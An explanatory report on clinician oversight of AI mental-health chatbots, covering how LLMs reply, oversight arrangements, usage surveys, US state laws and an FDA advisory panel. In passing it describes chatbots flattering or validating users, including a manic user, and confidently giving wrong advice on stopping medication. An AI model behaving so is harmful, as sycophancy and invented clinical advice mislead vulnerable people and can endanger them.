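# Clinician oversight and safety requirements for AI mental-health support tools

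## The tools and the kinds of clinician oversight

AI mental-health support tools are software that talks with people, in writing or speech, about distress, low mood, anxiety and similar problems. Current tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on a very large body of text that writes a new reply to each message. Some companies sell tools specifically for mental health, but many people use ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT for the same purpose, although their makers do not offer them as therapy. Usually no clinician reads the conversations. Lawmakers, professional bodies and companies disagree about whether that is acceptable, and they use the word "oversight" for very different arrangements.

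In a hypothetical case, a user writes at 2 a.m. that they have stopped taking their medication and feel like a burden to their family. Either statement alone would worry a clinician. Stopping some psychiatric drugs abruptly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, and clinicians treat feeling like a burden as a warning sign for suicide. But the user does not use the word "suicide" or ask for help.

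### How an LLM produces a reply

The product's software puts the user's new message at the end of a longer text, which contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier part of the conversation and perhaps some notes from previous sessions. The model breaks this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the reply is complete. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* (Bucher et al., 2025), a review of 55 studies of LLMs in mental health care, attributes the success of these models to self-attention, a mechanism that captures how parts of a text depend on one another. In the 2 a.m. message, it links "stopped" to "medication", and can link both to a remark about a new prescription forty lines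 earlier. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer.

Developers adjust the model further before release, using example replies and people's ratings of which replies they prefer. This stage produces much of the warm, attentive tone and some of the sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the reply less accurate. The calculation that produces a reply has no step for consulting the user's doctor or establishing whether a statement is true, and Bucher and colleagues note that LLMs remain prone to hallucination, meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact. A reply to the 2 a.m. message could explain confidently but wrongly how to come off an antidepressant.

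The model is also only one part of what the user encounters. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* (2026), an editorial in the journal *JMIR Mental Health*, separates the base model from the interface, the system prompt, the safety guardrails and the setting of use, and argues that these layers can determine whether a product misses a warning sign. The guardrails include automated checks, which are software that screens a message or a draft reply and can block it, change it or alert a person. Two apps with the same base model may therefore answer the 2 a.m. message quite differently. The same app may also answer it differently on another night, because the model usually chooses each token partly by chance.

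The first chatbots followed scripts. ELIZA, a 1960s program, matched keywords in what the user typed and returned a stock phrase, often the user's own words turned into a question. Many later self-help apps also followed predefined rules, which, as Bucher and colleagues point out, restrict what a user can enter. If no rule fits a user's 2 a.m. message, such an app might continue with the evening's breathing exercise. However, scripts made safety review easier because a psychologist could read every sentence the app would ever send before any patient used it. An LLM generates its replies only after the user has written something, so a clinician who wants to approve them must do so one at a time, while the user waits. Much of the disagreement over oversight stems from this difference.

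### Four kinds of product

One group consists of general-purpose chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini) and companion chatbots such as Replika, which offer the user an ongoing personal relationship. Bucher and colleagues report that some Replika users have formed bonds strong enough to amount to addiction. The makers of general-purpose and companion chatbots do not sell them as mental-health care or provide a clinician with them.

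The makers of wellness products such as the Headspace and Calm apps promise help with general wellbeing but do not claim to treat any condition, so these products usually do not undergo medical-device review. A product whose maker intends it to treat depression is legally a medical device, even if it is only software. The classification depends on the intended use, not the technology, so the same LLM could fall into either category.

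Torous and Cipriani (2025), in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, place the growth of LLMs in mental health mostly on the wellness side, and expect products to need more regulation and evidence as they move towards delivering treatment. They found that, as of August 2025, no chatbot maker accepted medical or legal responsibility for therapy in patients with a mental illness. One company that had built a model specifically for therapy told users in crisis that they were not allowed to use the service. Under a rule like that, the 2 a.m. user would lose access just after writing the message, if the company's software recognised it as a crisis.

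Tools that help clinicians form the last group. Torous and Cipriani mention AI scribes, which take notes during a session. *From "Help" to Helpful* (Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) studied the use of LLMs to write subject lines for emails to German counselling services. Clients tend to write subject lines such as "Help" or "Problem", so a counsellor with many open cases can't judge urgency from them. Eleven LLMs wrote new subject lines of up to six words for 23 email threads that experienced counsellors had composed for the study, and five counselling professionals and four AI systems graded the new subject lines. For one email about self-harm, the paper gives "Daughter hurts herself, worry and helplessness" as an example of a good subject line and "Problem with Child" as a poor one.

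With such a tool, the counsellor still writes the answer, but the software can affect the client by influencing which email the counsellor opens first. If it labelled the 2 a.m. message "Question about medication", the message might wait until the afternoon.

### Degrees of oversight

Developers often describe a product as having a "human in the loop". The editorial *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* cautions that the phrase can amount to symbolic reassurance. It argues that the phrase should count as a safety claim only if the description specifies who is responsible, how much of the conversation they see, when they step in and which parts of the patient's care they can change. Oversight of products that talk to patients varies a good deal on these points.

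| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | When | What the clinician can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The message and the draft reply | Before the patient receives anything | The whole reply |
| Live supervision with alerts | Conversations that an automated check flags, or that the clinician chooses to open | During the conversation, usually after the first replies | The rest of the conversation |
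| Review after the session | A transcript or a summary | Hours or days later | Later sessions and the treatment plan |
| Prescription with no later review | The patient, but none of the conversations | Before first use | Whether the patient gets the product |
| None | Nothing | Never | Nothing |

Under prior approval, the software drafts an answer to the 2 a.m. message within seconds and holds it in a queue until a clinician approves it. The patient may have a reply in minutes if a clinician works nights, but waits six hours if the first shift begins at eight, perhaps with an automatic notice that gives the number of a crisis line. The clinician can rewrite the draft, discard it, telephone the patient or contact whoever prescribed the drug. This arrangement gives clinicians more control over the wording than any other, but only if they read the drafts carefully. A clinician with sixty drafts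 to clear may approve one at a glance and can easily miss that a kind, well-written draft ignores the medication.

With live supervision, the tool answers the patient immediately, perhaps with a sympathetic reply that asks how long they have felt this way. Meanwhile, an automated check scores the patient's message for risk. If the score passes a threshold, an on-call clinician receives an alert, reads the conversation and can take over or start the crisis protocol, the set of steps for a user who appears to be at risk of suicide or other serious harm. By then the tool has sent its first reply and possibly several more. If the score falls short, which is quite possible for a message that never mentions suicide, no clinician reads the conversation that night, and the patient is no better protected than someone using an unsupervised tool.

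When review comes after the session, a clinician sees the exchange the next morning or at the end of the week. Reading whole transcripts takes time, so a service may supply a summary instead, possibly written by an LLM. If the summary omits the medication, the clinician won't see it either. The clinician can ring the patient, bring an appointment forward or take the patient off the tool, but cannot withdraw advice the patient has already read, such as a 2 a.m. suggestion to restart the drug at the old dose. In a supervised service, the AI talks to the patient directly and a clinician is responsible for overseeing it. Such a service combines alerts with later review, partly so that the review can pick up what the alerts missed.

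When a tool is prescribed with no later review, the clinician exercises judgement only at the start. For example, a clinician may assess a patient who is taking their medication, consider the risk low enough and prescribe the tool much as they would a drug. If the patient stops taking the medication some weeks later, the assessment no longer describes them, and the prescriber will probably learn this only if the patient mentions it at the next appointment.

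Without clinician oversight, the message goes to something like a general-purpose chatbot on the user's phone, and the reply depends entirely on the model, the system prompt and the automated checks. The reply may well be good, and may urge the user to call a crisis line now and speak to the prescriber in the morning. But no clinician is responsible for what happens next, and if the user closes the app, there may be no follow-up.

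### How many people use LLMs for support

Estimates range from under 3% to about half of those surveyed, mostly because researchers asked different people different questions. Two American polls from almost the same week show the effect of wording. For one of them, *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. They asked chatbot users whether they ever used one "for emotional support or advice". One in five of these users said yes, or 10% of all adults, and 4% of all adults used a chatbot for companionship. Among all adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from a chatbot, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

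KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, asked 1,343 US adults whether they had sought information or advice about their mental health from an AI tool in the past year, and 16% had. The question also covered people who only looked up a symptom. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns, as one would with a companion, 9% said they had done so, close to Pew's figure. Of those who had used AI for mental health, 42% said they later followed up with a mental-health professional. Among uninsured adults, 30% had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults.

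Surveys of young people diverge much more. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% said they had at some point sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in the team's previous survey, which used slightly different wording. In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) found a rate of only 2.7% among 24,132 students in England in the spring of 2025.

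The English survey covered only the past year and relied on schools that agreed to take part, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. It also asked about mental-health support in general, giving students a list of places where they might have found it, from websites to specialist services, with AI as one entry. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a bad day may not think of that as getting support, and Okechukwu and colleagues say that this framing may have produced a more conservative estimate.

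The largest headline figures tend to come from broad questions or narrower groups of respondents. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked 2,028 people about using AI for "companionship, emotional support, and social interaction". A third had done so, nearly 10% did so weekly and 4% daily. eWEEK reported these results under the title *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), although the question was about company and conversation, not treatment.

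Other surveys count only people who already use AI. Enock and Margetts found that 31% of regular LLM users use AI for mental-health support (*Large Language Models in the UK*). Gawel (2026) reports a study with a similar result for adult users of generative AI, in which the share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress (*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*). *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* surveyed US adults under 50 from a commercial panel that is not nationally representative, and found that about a third discussed mental-health concerns with AI more than once a week.

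*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates ran from 3% to 70% of AI users, and whose authors settled on about 27%. Since Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, that would mean roughly 13% of American adults. The calculation is crude, but it lands between the Pew and KFF figures, and something between a tenth and a sixth of US adults seems a fair reading of the current evidence. (The AI companies' own counts of users in crisis measure something different.)

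These surveys mostly concern general-purpose chatbots, so nearly all the use they record is unsupervised, though some of the users do have a clinician. In the sample of McBain and colleagues, 27.7% of young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, a higher share than among other young people. Yet 63.3% of all the young people who took such advice had told nobody about it. The 2 a.m. user got the medication from someone, and that prescriber could easily be unaware of the chatbot.

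Proposals for what to require of these tools fall into three groups. The first would require a licensed professional, whom the state can discipline for providing bad therapy, to approve what the patient receives. This approach has some support in US state law. The second would let the AI treat patients directly if a clinician supervises the service, receives alerts and can take over. The third would allow use without a clinician if the product meets set conditions.

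## The case that a licensed professional must approve what the patient receives

Supporters of prior approval believe that a reply to someone in distress is clinical advice, and that clinical advice should reach a patient only after a qualified person has approved it. Their argument has four steps, and legislators in several US states have written parts of it into law since 2025. Some of the steps are reasons to have a clinician read every reply, but others are only reasons to have a clinician in charge.

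### The argument, step by step

The first reason to require a professional's approval is that patients may not be able to tell when an LLM is wrong. People usually take clear, confident writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject, but an LLM's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Suppose the tool tells a user at 2 a.m. to go back on half the dose of a medication for a week and then stop for good. That could be reasonable or much too fast, depending on the drug and how long the user has taken it, and the user couldn't tell which from the wording.

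Patients are less able to judge an AI tool's advice about medication or diagnosis than a breathing exercise or the number of a crisis line. They also can't judge much of what a human therapist tells them, so states examine therapists before licensing them. After that, nobody approves each thing a therapist says. A supporter of prior approval can reply that a licence is useful evidence because a competent therapist will probably still be competent next week, whereas an LLM may answer the same message differently on another night, and its maker may replace the model. The patient's inability to judge is therefore a good reason to check every clinically important reply, but only until someone can examine a model and rely on the result.

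The next step in the argument is that the model works only from text. Representative Amy Kuhn, who sponsored Maine's law, described therapeutic decisions, conversations with clients and treatment recommendations as core tasks, and testified that these depend on a professional's "training, experience, judgment, and ethical decision making", as quoted in the Sun Journal. A therapist who has treated the 2 a.m. user for a year might know about an earlier overdose, or notice on the telephone that the user's speech has slowed. But a clinician who clears drafts from a queue may never have met the patient, and without the medical record has the same few lines of text as the model. A company could also give the model the record, so the clinician's advantage is being able to find out more by ringing the patient or the prescriber. The argument therefore supports approval by a clinician who knows the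 patient and can act, but gives little support to approval by a stranger.

Supporters also point to the people whom errors harm. Joy Alafia, who directs the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, warned in a statement published by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla that the technology can worsen psychotic episodes or "simply provide validation" in place of therapeutic guidance. Someone who is becoming manic and plans to give away their savings may get an admiring reply and rate it highly, and a company that relies on ratings and complaints to find bad replies would miss it.

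This is the best argument for approving replies before the patient sees them, because a later review can't withdraw a reply that the patient has already acted on. It is much stronger for people with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts than for someone nervous about an exam. It supports having an independent check but doesn't show that a clinician would be a good one, since human reviewers miss errors too. Waiting for approval also puts the same vulnerable people at risk, since a patient in crisis at 2 a.m. may be worse off with no answer until 8 a.m. than with an imperfect answer immediately.

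The last step is about enforceable duties. A licensing board can suspend a therapist who gives dangerous advice, but it has no such power over a model, and Torous and Cipriani found no chatbot maker that accepted responsibility for therapy. Legislators can also impose duties on companies, as the state laws described below do, but a licensed person has a continuing professional duty to one particular patient, which a company usually lacks.

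That duty calls for a named clinician with the power to change the patient's care, but the clinician doesn't have to read every reply, just as a senior doctor doesn't have to approve each sentence a trainee speaks. If a company pays one clinician to approve hundreds of drafts a day, the clinician's signature may mainly give the company someone to blame rather than protect patients.

### The Illinois Act

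The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, puts much of this argument into law. Its central rule bars any individual, corporation or entity from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. "Therapy" covers services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. A company cannot satisfy this rule by having a staff psychologist watch over a chatbot, because the psychologist would not be conducting the therapy.

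The Act then limits what licensed professionals may do themselves. They may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping notes or finding referrals, as long as they take full responsibility for the system's outputs. They may not let AI do four things:

1. make independent therapeutic decisions;
2. engage in therapeutic communication with clients directly, whatever form it takes;
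3. produce treatment plans or recommendations for therapy that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
4. detect emotions or mental states.

Only the rule on recommendations and treatment plans mentions review and approval, so a therapist may ask an LLM for a draft treatment plan, correct it and adopt it. The word "independent" in the rule on therapeutic decisions probably has a similar effect, because a decision that the therapist reviews and adopts is no longer the software's own. The other two rules have no such exception. Therapeutic communication includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting. A therapist in Illinois is therefore not allowed to let a chatbot comfort a client between sessions, even if the therapist watches the conversation live or reads all of it afterwards.

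This makes the legality of prior approval itself slightly uncertain. If an LLM drafts the answer to the 2 a.m. message and a therapist reads, corrects and sends it, the AI has arguably not interacted "directly" with the client. The law firm Orrick takes that view in *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) and concludes that professionals may endorse and deliver AI-written messages. However, the Act's definitions of both permitted kinds of support exclude therapeutic communication, so drafting a therapeutic message is hard to fit into either. Orrick's reading seems more sensible, but it isn't stated in the Act.

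The ban on detecting emotions or mental states could have a worse effect because, read literally, it would require therapists to turn off alerts that a patient may be suicidal. Software that scores a message for suicide risk is, on a plain reading, detecting a mental state, and the Act makes no exception for safety. The state may well interpret the ban more narrowly.

The consent rule applies when a professional uses AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed. The professional must tell the patient in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and the patient must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up window doesn't count as agreement. The patient can withdraw consent later.

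The Act exempts religious counselling and peer support. It also exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. Peer support must come from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or of recovery from substance use, so a chatbot that claims such experience does not qualify. The self-help exemption is much more useful to software companies. A workbook plainly qualifies, and the maker of an LLM app that talks about stress and sleep can argue that the app does too, as long as it does not promise therapy.

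The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the four restrictions do not apply to psychiatrists. (Read literally, the central rule would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, which can hardly be what legislators meant.)

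When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act, IDFPR said in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that the law would protect patients from unqualified AI products and protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. The second reason doesn't weaken the first, but it means that a given restriction in the Act may not have a safety purpose.

### How the other state laws differ

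The **Nevada** Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) took effect a month earlier, on 1 July 2025. It forbids companies to offer an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not state or imply that their AI can provide such care, or call it a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks, such as managing session notes, and must check its output for accuracy. Nevada therefore has no equivalent of the Illinois rule that lets a therapist approve an AI-drafted treatment plan, and its rules for clinicians are the strictest of the seven states compared here.

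Moen (2026) writes in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* that **Rhode Island** copied the Illinois structure "almost word for word", but the state changed the most important part. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) forbids AI to talk therapeutically with clients only where there is no established relationship, meaning that a provider has agreed to diagnose and treat the patient and the patient has consented. Within such a relationship, AI may hold the conversation but may not make independent decisions or determine the treatment plan. The provider is responsible for clinical judgement and "reasonable therapeutic oversight", but not for the vendor's design, algorithms or outputs. This is much closer to a supervised service than to prior approval.

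The Rhode Island law also exempts tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed and cleared. If a patient mentions using a chatbot on their own initiative, the law allows the professional to advise on it and requires them to monitor the patient's safety and discuss the risks. The 2 a.m. user would benefit from that rule only after telling the therapist about the chatbot, and most of the young people in the survey by McBain and colleagues had told nobody.

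Vermont comes closest to explicitly requiring approval. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), in force since 17 June 2026, bars companies from offering mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Professionals may use AI tools that comply with federal health-privacy law, provided that the professional "reviews and approves any mental health services". The Act doesn't settle whether a service is each message, which a clinician would then have to approve, or the whole course of treatment, in which case it may be enough to approve the programme and follow the patient's progress. It defines mental health services as working through therapeutic communications and decisions, which fits the broader reading a little better.

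For FDA-authorised software, the Vermont law requires only that a professional prescribe or recommend it, so a clinician could do that once and never see a conversation. The law's list of professionals includes peer support workers and psychotherapists who are on a state roster but hold no licence, so some people who can approve an AI's work in Vermont could not do so in Illinois. Breaches by companies fall under Vermont's consumer protection law, and private individuals can sue.

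The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) lets AI communicate therapeutically with a client only while the clinician takes part in real time, and reading the exchange afterwards does not count. A therapist and client could work through an exercise with a chatbot during an appointment, which Illinois would forbid, but the therapist couldn't leave the chatbot with the client overnight. The bill also requires the clinician to review and approve treatment plans generated by AI.

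Companies without a clinician have far more freedom in Colorado. The law does not stop them from offering the conversation itself, but they may not claim that their AI provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed person's services, or that users have the confidentiality they would have with a therapist. An earlier version of the bill would have made it unlawful to offer psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional provided it, but legislators removed that rule before passing it.

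Colorado exempts self-help, journaling, coaching and similar tools if they do not diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Products that the FDA has authorised to deliver behavioural health interventions are exempt on the same conditions. This is odd, because a company would normally seek authorisation to treat a disorder, so few such products are likely to qualify.

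Maine's governor signed *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 13 April 2026. According to the law firm Orrick, the act bars anyone from offering therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with exceptions for approved research and for tools that certain federal health agencies have authorised. Violating it can count as an unfair trade practice. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, adds that professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support within the scope of their licence.

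Tennessee's law has one operative sentence, which forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". The law is less than a page long but lets private parties sue, according to LexBlog (2026). It has no rule on what an AI may discuss with a user or what a clinician must review.

| State | In force | What a company may not do | What a clinician may let AI do |
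|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | Offer AI specifically programmed to provide professional care, or claim that AI can provide it | Administrative tasks only |
| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | Offer therapy that a licensed professional does not conduct | Support tasks, and draft treatment plans for approval; no therapeutic conversation |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | Offer mental health services that a professional does not provide | Assist, if the professional reviews and approves the services |
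| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | Offer therapy that a licensed professional does not conduct | Talk with a consenting patient whom the clinician has agreed to treat |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Advertise AI as a qualified professional | No rule |
| Maine | July 2026 | Offer therapy that a licensed professional does not provide | Administrative and supplementary support |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or equals a licensed person's services | Talk with a client while the clinician takes part; draft treatment plans for approval |

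### Why the counts of bans disagree

Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) counts all seven of these states. Moen counts six states with laws on AI therapy or mental-health chatbots, leaving out Maine and Colorado and adding Utah, which regulates such chatbots but permits them. Moen finds that only four of the six prohibit the service itself. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) has a lower total partly because it covers only one year. None of these lists includes Nebraska, although Hooper Lundy Bookman's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that an April 2026 Nebraska law forbids conversational AI services from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care.

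Calling all seven state laws bans is misleading. Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Vermont and Maine restrict the service itself, though Rhode Island allows AI to treat patients under a clinician's care. Tennessee restricts only what companies claim. Colorado limits companies' claims and clinicians' conduct but lets a company offer a chatbot with no clinician.

The published effective dates conflict as well. Rhode Island's therapy law takes effect on passage under its own text, and Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) gives the date as 22 June 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health gives 1 January 2027, which is the date for a separate Rhode Island law on companion chatbots that the governor signed in the same month as the therapy law. For Maine, Orrick gives 14 July and Becker's Behavioral Health gives 29 July.

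### California's vetoed bill

California came close to joining the stricter states. Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers backed Senator Steve Padilla's bill, SB 903. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records the board's position on the July version as "support if amended". LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 on 30 August and the Senate accepted the final text 40 to 0 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

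California's SB 903 would have prohibited AI from providing or advertising therapy, according to *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. It also contained rules for clinicians similar to those in Illinois. These included bans on letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, with licensing boards responsible for enforcement, according to GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026).

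Governor Newsom objected mainly to the bill's breadth. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a clinical commentator's account of the veto message, explains that he objected in particular to a requirement for direct approval of routine screening determinations. Under the bill, software could add up a patient's answers to a mental-health questionnaire, but a professional had to interpret the total. A clinic that screens every new patient would need a clinician to interpret each result, including the many that show nothing of concern.

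TechNet, which represents technology companies, had made a similar complaint. Canadian Lawyer's *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* quotes its warning of a "clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools when every county in the state is short of behavioural health workers. Padilla's office had acknowledged that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers.

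Screening can still harm patients. If software wrongly scores a patient as low risk, the patient may wait weeks for an appointment and has no way to discover the mistake. A narrower bill might require a clinician to review high and borderline scores and a sample of the low ones. This would take far less clinical time but would still miss some patients.

Despite the veto, Newsom invited further work on protecting professional judgement and signed another bill, AB 1979, which, according to Nonalgorithmic, bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed people. California already prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing their advice, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 903. Even without Padilla's bill, then, California's rules on what companies may claim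 are close to Tennessee's.

### The gap around general-purpose chatbots

Critics object that these laws mostly cover products that call themselves therapy, while the great majority of people who seek emotional support from AI use general-purpose chatbots. Nevada's main ban probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, because it is not "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care. A conversation on someone's phone does not take place in the "clinical or professional setting" described in Illinois's law. Yet the first three steps of the argument for approval fully apply to that conversation: the user can't judge the advice, the model doesn't have the user's history, and a person in crisis may not notice a bad reply.

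The gap is narrower in some states than critics suggest. Nevada forbids companies from knowingly programming any AI system to present itself as a therapist, and Colorado's rule on claims covers a system's outputs as well as its advertising. Both could apply to a general-purpose chatbot that told a user it was a licensed counsellor. Vermont's law may go further, because its definition of therapeutic communication does not require a clinical setting and it has no exemption for self-help products. However, the interaction must be "intended to diagnose or treat" a mental health concern. A general-purpose chatbot's maker would deny any such intention, but someone harmed by advice about stopping a drug could ask a court to infer it from what the product did.

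Defenders of the laws have a reasonable case for why legislators began with therapy. In Alafia's account, a client who seeks therapy trusts the human on the other side of the conversation, and a product that calls itself therapy draws on that trust. Someone who opens a general-purpose chatbot has not been promised therapy. According to testimony for the Maine bill, published by the Maine Legislature, states can also enforce these rules without a separate system because they fit into the "existing professional accountability framework." Licensing boards already investigate therapists and have never regulated general-purpose software. Defenders can add that rules about everything else fit better in other laws, such as those on companion chatbots.

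That answer justifies policing the word "therapy", but it is less convincing as a defence of the limits on clinicians, because those limits can push patients towards tools with less oversight. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the state could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Whether the treatment is safe and effective is a question for evidence, but the incentive towards less oversight is visible in the statutes. A Colorado therapist is not allowed to let a chatbot treat a client's depression between appointments, even if the therapist would read each conversation the next morning, but a company that employs no therapist can offer that client much the same conversation if it avoids the claims that the law forbids.

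## The case that AI may treat patients within a supervised service

Supporters of supervised services agree that every patient needs a responsible clinician, but they think that approving each reply wastes the clinician's time. They would have the clinician choose suitable patients, follow their progress, respond to alerts and take over when the software is inadequate. A therapist who lets a client use a chatbot overnight and reads the conversation the next morning is providing such a service on a very small scale.

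### Why supervise the service and not each reply

The argument starts from a shortage of clinicians. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) reports that 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness and that many of them do not get consistent treatment. Requiring a clinician to approve each AI reply before the patient receives it does little to relieve the shortage. If a chatbot sends forty replies in a session and a clinician takes thirty seconds to read and approve each one, the clinician spends twenty minutes, which is long enough to hold a short session with the patient. Prior approval would hardly work at all by telephone, because the patient would wait in silence before every reply.

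Most of what a therapist says in a session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour, is routine, such as asking what went through the patient's mind before an argument or which planned activities the patient managed that week. A clinician adds little by approving such questions. Supervision lets the clinician spend time on more useful work, such as noticing before treatment starts that a thyroid problem may explain a patient's low mood, or phoning a patient who has stopped taking medication.

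Psychiatrists already treat patients with drugs in roughly this way. They assess the patient, write a prescription and check the effects some weeks later, and nobody watches the patient take each tablet. The comparison is imperfect because an LLM's replies vary in a way that tablets from the same bottle do not.

A supervised service therefore depends heavily on its choice of patients and on its alerts. If the 2 a.m. user were a patient of such a service, a clinician would have recorded the medication at the start and would know whom to ring about it, but wouldn't see the message until an alert or a later review. The case for supervised AI treatment is much stronger for a stable patient with mild depression than for someone whose condition could change overnight.

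### The FDA's advisory meeting of November 2025

A panel advising the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, reached a similar view on 6 November 2025. The Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency, met online to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), lists eleven members, including three psychiatrists, a psychologist, two cardiologists, a neurologist and a computer scientist. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said general-purpose chatbots were outside the meeting's scope.

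The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) sets out a hypothetical case that the agency gave the panel. A doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depressive disorder. The patient has occasionally been tearful from stress and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes an LLM-based product that imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The product is for adults aged 22 or over who are not in therapy.

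As the FDA described the product, nobody would necessarily look at the patient's conversations after the prescription. The panel's advice would make it much closer to a supervised service. Members wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient fully before prescribing, partly to check whether substance use or metabolic illness could be causing the symptoms. They also said that the clinician and patient should agree on a plan in case the symptoms worsened, that the app might offer a single button for reaching human help, and that the prescriber should be able to see how the patient was using the app.

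*FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, wanted regular feedback because whoever prescribed the tool would feel some responsibility for whether it worked, as with a drug. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist, wanted clinicians to review conversations and patients to be able to reach a human. He thought this "almost certainly needs to be the case at the first stage", before anyone considered letting patients use the tools alone.

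#### Evidence, monitoring and labelling

The panel saw real benefits in the prescription product, among them shorter waits, help for rural patients and earlier warning that someone needed more care. It also wanted much better evidence than most digital tools have. According to the minutes, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members asked for:

- comparison groups that receive something more than a place on a waiting list;
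- trials that exclude as few kinds of patient as possible;
- measures of how well patients function in daily life, as well as the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire;
- the rate at which the product misses safety events, such as signs of self-harm;
- testing in steps, beginning with clinician oversight.

Waiting lists make weak comparisons because the people on them get no attention, so almost any product that gives users attention may look effective beside them. John Torous, one of the psychiatrists, suggested comparing an AI therapist with medication, going for a walk or chatting to a bot about something unrelated to health. The rate of missed safety events matters most for a supervised service, because a clinician who relies on alerts is unlikely to learn promptly about a patient the software has wrongly classified as safe.

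The panel wanted the maker to monitor the product once patients were using it, checking for declining performance after model updates, overuse, and gradual expansion into untested purposes. Patients and clinicians would need a clear way to report harm. The label should tell patients that the product is an AI system and not a human therapist. It should also cover the product's purpose, who may prescribe it, privacy, cost, what to do in a crisis, and the evidence that the product works. Several members wanted the label to name the underlying model too.

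#### How the advice changed with the scenario

The FDA then changed the case, removing first the prescriber, then the diagnosis, and then the limit to one illness. It also asked about patients aged 21 or under. According to the minutes, the panel asked for more each time.

| Scenario | How the panel saw it | What members wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription, adults with diagnosed depression | Promising, with substantial risks | A full evaluation, an escalation plan and trials that start with clinician oversight |
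| No prescription, depression already diagnosed | Conceivable only for mild depression | Evidence as strong as for supervised use, a check that the diagnosis is real, long-term safety data |
| No prescription, software diagnoses and treats depression | Substantially riskier | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, a way to stop use or call in a human |
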